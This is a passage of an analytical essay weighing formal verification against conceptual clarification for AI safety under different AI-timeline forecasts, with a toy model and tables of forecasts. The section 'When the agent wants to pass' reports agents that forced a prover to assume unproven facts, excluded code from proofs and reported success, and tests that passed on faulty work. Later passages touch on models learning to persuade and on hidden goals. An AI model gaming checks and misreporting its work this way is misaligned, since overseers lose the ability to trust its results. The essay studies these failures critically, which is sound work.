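Assumptions can fail too, as the tank's did when the engineers misjudged how often the level rises. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official mathematical description of their processor as a world model and found an error in it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, gives another example, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The post's author removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack what was left. In 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But according to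 the post, it crashed a part of the program for which nobody had written a specification, using a tiny file labelled as containing an enormous one, and it found a memory error in the software on which every Lean program runs.

This result is encouraging for verified code and agrees with the experience of HACMS and CompCert. One of the program's main theorems also shows how much depends on the choice of specification. It states that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. That requirement is sensible but not enough by itself, because a program that left every file unchanged would also meet it.

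### When the agent wants to pass

People also have to watch for agents that pass a check without doing the work. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some required facts, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof, which is harder to ban because it is sometimes legitimate.

Larger projects have had the same trouble. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, that wrote about 45,000 lines of proof and 87,000 lines of Rust for programs that check other programs' answers. In several cases an agent's own tests passed on faulty work. One checker had been verified but could still print the wrong verdict, and one comparison reported no differences because it had the wrong file names and compared nothing. Independent review and tests with planted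 errors exposed the faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence.

Proof checkers meet that standard, but nothing comparable exists for specifications. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof easier by weakening the specification, and a person has to notice. Specifications can also be flawed without any intent to cheat. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

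### How far AI helps with specifications

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks translating what a user wants into checkable statements deserves to be its own research field. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A proof can't show which one the user meant. Lahiri considers checking specifications the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is correct.

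Some of the checking can be automated. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong". One can test such a specification by changing a known right answer to a wrong one and seeing whether the specification still accepts it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The specification also accepts an empty list, because an empty list has no elements that could break the rules. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass. Adding a requirement that every shared element appear in the result fixes this.

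AI can also help the user decide. TiCoder, a tool from Lahiri and his colleagues, has a language model write several programs for the same request, looks for an input that gives different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

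Philosophers use a similar method on definitions of harm. For instance, two candidate definitions disagree about Batman's heart attack. An AI system could probably produce thousands of such cases, and Ammann's programme funds tools that would expose edge cases and hidden assumptions in this way. But TiCoder works because the user knows the answer on seeing the question, whereas specialists understood the drowning soldier case and still disagreed about it.

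*Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, describes a contest that offers outsiders points for finding mistakes in a formal specification of Solidity, a language for contracts on blockchains. Contestants look for programs on which the specification and the existing compiler behave differently, and an AI agent then reviews and corrects the specification. This is a good way to improve a specification, but it again requires a compiler to compare it with.

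There is fair evidence from 2026 that AI helps people write down what they already want or what an existing system already does, but little evidence that it can supply a missing concept. The agents that helped verify xv6 drafted intermediate specifications, but they worked within a framework that two experienced researchers had designed, and the framework's underlying logic came from earlier human work.

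### Research without a score

The results on AI doing its own research follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's work on automated researchers, from August 2026, used problems with measurable targets, so both the agents and their supervisors could use a score to tell whether an idea had helped. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues studied questions without such a target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with another company's model on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

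Two cases are very few, and both were questions about machine learning, not about the meaning of agency. The authors may also have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions themselves. But competent engineering with unconvincing conclusions is what one would expect if agents depend on feedback.

Philipp concludes from his own project that an agent can be trusted to establish only as much as its feedback can confirm. He once let an agent try to prove that P is not equal to NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and abandoned the attempt after a few hours. A computer can reliably check any finished proof of this, but nothing shows whether half a proof is on the right track. In a search for the right definition of corrigibility, the agent would also get no reliable signal along the way, and people could not be sure that the definition it settled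 on was right.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the difficulty of evaluating conceptual research as a central obstacle. People can judge some research by whether a number goes up, and most science by experiment, but they have to judge conceptual research largely by thinking about the arguments, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement. He therefore expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate, and hopes that progress there will help people evaluate AI's conceptual work.

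Weak evaluation also causes problems in training. Developers can reward a model for each proof that a checker accepts, which can provide millions of reliable training examples. If they reward it for definitions that people find convincing, it may learn to persuade people rather than to produce good definitions, as Dai feared of the AI system that talks him out of his goals. A model with a hidden goal of getting people to adopt a flawed definition of control would have a good opportunity to do so, but it could not get a false theorem past a sound checker.

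Conceptual work can be checked to some extent. If a definition has an absurd consequence, something is wrong with the definition. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button exposed a problem of this kind. A theorist who proposes a new definition of corrigibility could now ask AI to prove that no agent satisfies it, or that some obviously dangerous agent does. This would eliminate bad definitions faster, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining ones is right.

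### Two conclusions from the same facts

The case for building now is that the main objection to demonstration projects used to be how much work they took, and that amount is falling quickly. ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI on this basis. If a proof takes weeks instead of years, a small team can attempt something the size of seL4, and regulators have less reason not to ask for proofs.

Starting with an imperfect definition is also less risky when proofs take less work. The seL4 team had to be careful about what it specified because one modest change could take a person-year. With AI agents to repair the proof, a team could write a rough specification, build to it, find out what it had left out, and try again. As in cryptography, this works only if people can survive the mistakes, which is a reasonable assumption for a file compressor but not for a very capable agent.

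Advocates of clarification can reply that because proofs now take less work, writing them is a bad use of scarce people. If agents can do in days what took a specialist months, a mathematician who spends the year proving things about a power grid adds little beyond what the agents would have done anyway. The same mathematician might instead contribute a definition that no agent can yet produce. Dalrymple applied the same reasoning to the £18m award.

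This second argument is right about where human effort is becoming scarce, but it supports conceptual clarification in a broader sense than agent foundations. Most of the specifications here failed because nobody had specified the right number of bits or considered a file whose stated size is false. Fixing these errors takes engineers who know the domain and read carefully. A general theory of agents would not have helped. For a verified grid or a hospital's drug supply, the next person to hire is probably someone who can question the specification.

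Careful reading is not enough to check the specification of an assistant that acts on its own across many domains, because there is no standard to compare it with. Making proofs easier to produce helps less in this case. It would let a developer prove more about a capable system, sooner, but only relative to notions of harm and control that remain disputed. Few people can improve those notions, and so far AI has given them better tools for testing a proposal than for finding one.

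## How do AI timelines change the order?

The few people who can improve notions like control may need many years to do it. They may not have that long if AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, are short. Short timelines make a project that finishes in three years look better than one that finishes in ten. But the slower project might be worth much more, and it might have to start now because nobody can speed it up later.

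### Reasons to work early and reasons to wait

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the general considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see a distant threat clearly, so early work may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

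Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A field heading the wrong way should change course as soon as possible. Skills and better organisations pay off for longer if people build them sooner, and an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

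Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore advised spending the decade to 2024 mainly on recruitment, skills and choosing a direction, and leaving more of the direct research for later. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects dangerous AI within five years should mostly do direct work, since the problem is close enough to understand and there is little time left to benefit from recruitment and training.

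This doesn't settle which direct work to do, because with both priorities it can be hard to foresee what will be useful later. ARIA cancelled its £18m award partly because AI companies were going to build much of the same capability anyway. MIRI wrote its agent foundations agenda years before large language models became the leading kind of AI, and theorists still disagree about how much of it applies to these models. Both priorities can also help people choose a direction early, since an impossibility theorem can steer designers away from a dead end and a demonstration can attract engineers. Conceptual clarification has the stronger claim to an early start, mainly because more of its steps have to be done in sequence.

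### Can money speed up conceptual work?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI when he wrote *A note about differential technological development* (2022), thinks serial depth matters far more than Ord suggested. He imagines that making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 go to four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. Research that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought dangerous AI two years closer would leave the four problems unsolved.

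Soares gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of slow problems. He thinks each required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often advance with slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained on those concepts, finds better ones. If AI safety needs three such rounds, they can't be completed in five years, however much funding is available.

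Two famous successes are weak evidence, but the history of cryptography fits the pattern fairly well. Each new definition of security addressed weaknesses in the previous one, and the process took about fifteen years. However, the last step, from Naor and Yung's definition to Rackoff and Simon's, took only one year, so sequential steps don't have to take long.

If Soares is right, funders have to support conceptual clarification early, because they can't make up for a late start by hiring more people. But an early start helps only if there is time to finish. A funder who expects the work to take 25 years and dangerous AI to arrive in five would do better to spend the money on delaying dangerous AI, which is roughly what MIRI decided. The argument also counts against any demonstration project that makes AI more capable, since that would leave less time for the conceptual work.

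One commenter on the post pointed out that the examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can speed up a great deal, as it does in wartime. A defender replied that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe even in principle, so there is no well-specified engineering problem to speed up. The commenter also argued that people have to know which problems are slow before they can prioritize them, and that they may learn this from the faster research. That is a good reason to run a few demonstrations early, even for someone who expects conceptual work to take longest.

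The best reply is that these steps take a certain amount of thinking, and AI systems may think much faster than people. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, doubted that human researchers alone could work out how to align superintelligence in a decade. But he found it plausible that a billion AI researchers with human-level ability, thinking a hundred times as fast, could do it in a few years. At that speed, 25 years of thought would take three months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that better ways to divide and coordinate research, such as teams of AI agents, let a project use more effort.

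Kokotajlo's scenario requires the AIs doing the research to be aligned already, so it assumes some of what the conceptual work was meant to provide. One of Soares's commenters thinks a practical craft would be enough at that stage if it kept roughly human-level AI under control until that AI helped develop something better. This may be right, but so far AI agents have done conceptual research poorly, and people find such research hard to check. A funder could reasonably expect AI to shorten the conceptual work without relying on it to do so.

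### When is the slower project worth it?

A toy model, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, shows how AI timelines affect the choice. It assumes that clarification takes 10 years to produce results and a demonstration takes 3, and that each is useful only if dangerous AI has not arrived by then. It also assumes that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, with a 50% chance that it arrives within m years. The probability that it has not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/m).

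Let C be the value of successful clarification and D the value of a successful demonstration. Clarification has the higher expected value if

C × 2^(−10/m) > D × 2^(−3/m), or C/D > 2^(7/m).

| Median arrival (m) | Chance that clarification is in time | Chance that a demonstration is in time | How many times as much clarification must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3% | 35% | 11.3 |
| 5 years | 25% | 66% | 2.6 |
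| 20 years | 71% | 90% | 1.3 |

If the median AI timeline is 20 years, the delay hardly matters, and a funder can choose mainly by value. If the median is 2 years, clarification has to be worth more than eleven times as much as guaranteed-safe AI projects to come first.

The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. If m is 5 and help from AI cuts clarification from 10 years to 5, the threshold falls from 2.6 to about 1.3. Now suppose clarification still takes 10 years, but a demonstration has value only if its concepts are right, which has a probability of 0.25. The threshold then falls to a quarter of its original value, about 0.66, so clarification should come first even if it is worth only two thirds as much as a successful demonstration.

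A 25% chance that the concepts are right is much too low an estimate for a power-grid controller, because engineers already know which voltages and frequencies are acceptable, but it may be too high for a general-purpose assistant that must never harm anyone. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable when they succeed, clarification should come first at m = 5 whenever the demonstration's concepts have less than a 38% chance of being right. At m = 2, that threshold falls to 9%. Short timelines therefore favour demonstrations in domains where the concepts are already sound, but they don't justify a demonstration built on a definition that is almost certainly wrong.

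The model leaves out partial results, which matter more for clarification because it is the slower project. For example, cryptographers were using semantic security years before they had the stronger definition. If half the value of clarification arrived after 5 years and the rest after 10, the threshold at m = 5 would be about 1.8 instead of 2.6.

It also treats the two kinds of work as separate, although each can teach people how to do the other. A project like the provable lock might save theorists years of work on less useful questions, and a definition of harm could keep a project team from building the wrong thing.

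A third omission is work whose benefits come after dangerous AI arrives. A verified power grid would do much of its good then, when it came under attack. A definition that came too late for the first dangerous system might still help people design later ones, if they were still able to.

### What the forecasts imply

Forecasters disagree about m by more than a factor of ten, partly because they forecast different events. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

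*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo thinks AI now makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed, and that this gain doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when programming is 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growth from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder around May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of the current speed-up. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

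The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding milestone. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median respondent in each group considers 80% likely.

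Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions on when general AI will arrive. The "weakly general" version is a single system that meets a list of established benchmarks, and the stronger version also requires skill with robots. In October 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the strong one.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date | m from October 2026, in years | Threshold for clarification |
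|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 0.9 | Over 200 |
| Kokotajlo's simple calculation | Automated coder | About May 2028 | 1.6 | About 20 |
| Kokotajlo in July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | 2.2 | About 9 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | 21 | 1.3 |
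| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 | 24 | 1.2 |

None of these events marks when AI becomes dangerous. A system could meet the weak Metaculus milestone without threatening anyone, and one that can't control a robot could still attack a power grid. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Simply adding that to their median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in early 2030, months before their date for the first general AI with robotics.

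The two priorities may also have different deadlines. Demonstrations that protect infrastructure must be ready before AI can seriously attack it. A definition of corrigibility must be ready before people lose the ability to correct an AI system, which may happen later. If m is 2 for the demonstration and 5 for clarification, their chances of being ready in time are 35% and 25%, so clarification needs to be worth only 1.4 times as much as the demonstration.

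There are reasons to doubt both ends of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, which measures this, had already reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. But Lifland and colleagues find that progress has been only about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. It also notes that a system could meet Metaculus's definition of general AI without being able to do most remote jobs.

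A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe should average the chances of finishing in time across forecasts, not pick a date in the middle. Suppose she thinks m is equally likely to be 2 or 20. Her overall median is then 5.2 years, which would give a threshold of about 2.5 in the simple model. Averaging over the two cases instead gives clarification a 37% chance of finishing in time and a demonstration 63%, so the threshold is only 1.7. Slow work gets most of its expected value from the possibility that timelines are long, which a single median understates.

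Ord draws a similar lesson in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*. He argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this should affect how people divide the work. In formal AI safety, different funders could prepare for different dates instead of all preparing for the median. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also allows for long timelines. The group's model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because they seemed overconfident.

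### Waiting for better tools

Goldhaber and Omohundro accept that time may be short, but in *Provably Safe AI* they advise against large efforts to build with today's tools. They wrote in 2024 that a team might need a year to build and test a system that used AI to control an industrial process safely, but that two years later an AI tool might produce a formally verified version from a specification in an afternoon.

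In that example, the team that starts at once finishes after one year and the team that waits finishes after two. Waiting saves labour but delays the result by a year, and at m = 5 the chance that dangerous AI arrives during that year is about 11%. If the job took five years with the old tools, waiting would also save time, because the team that waited would finish three years before the other.

Their two years have now passed. Philipp's experience with one security component comes close to their prediction, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich's operating system still took more than three months. The prediction was roughly right for small components with a known specification, but too optimistic for whole systems.

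The advice still leaves work to do in the meantime. Goldhaber and Omohundro's first project is better methods for writing specifications, and Omohundro said in the comments that people can work out what they want AI systems to accomplish before those systems are powerful enough to build it. This favours writing specifications over building large systems by hand, but the specification work is mostly codifying engineering knowledge rather than developing a general theory of agency. Physical infrastructure is an exception, because a better proof tool won't speed up the replacement of millions of locks or voting machines.

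Conceptual work could also wait for AI that is good at philosophy, but waiting is riskier there than it is for proofs. A team can test better proof tools on a finished program, whereas people would have trouble telling whether an AI was good enough at philosophy. If such an AI doesn't arrive, they will also have lost years of work.

### What a slowdown would change

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Governments could lengthen m by slowing development. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026, proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence creates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published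 tentative proposals for slowing development within the United States. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%, but even that would change the comparison a good deal. Assume that m is 2.2 years without an agreement, in line with Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, and that with an agreement nothing dangerous arrives before 2040. If there is no chance of an agreement, clarification has to be worth about 9 times as much as a demonstration. With a 5% chance, it has to be worth about 4.6 times as much, and with a 20% chance, about 2.2 times. Clarification benefits more because it is slower and would almost never finish in time without an agreement.

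This calculation makes Plan A look somewhat better than it is. The plan allows AI that outperforms top human experts by the mid-2030s, and such systems could be dangerous well before 2040. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. An agreement could also collapse after companies had kept building data centres for years. The race would then resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and researchers could have less time than if nobody had paused. Under Plan A, the parties would therefore destroy the new data centres if the agreement failed.

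Before a slowdown could begin, engineers would also have to build equipment that lets each country check what the other's data centres are doing without learning its secrets. Kokotajlo wants technical people to start building it now. Ammann has suggested that proofs could help with such checks, so a demonstration project could make an agreement more likely and give the theorists more time. On the assumptions above, if working equipment raised the chance of an agreement from 5% to 10%, the chance that a ten-year clarification project finished in time would rise from about 9% to about 14%.
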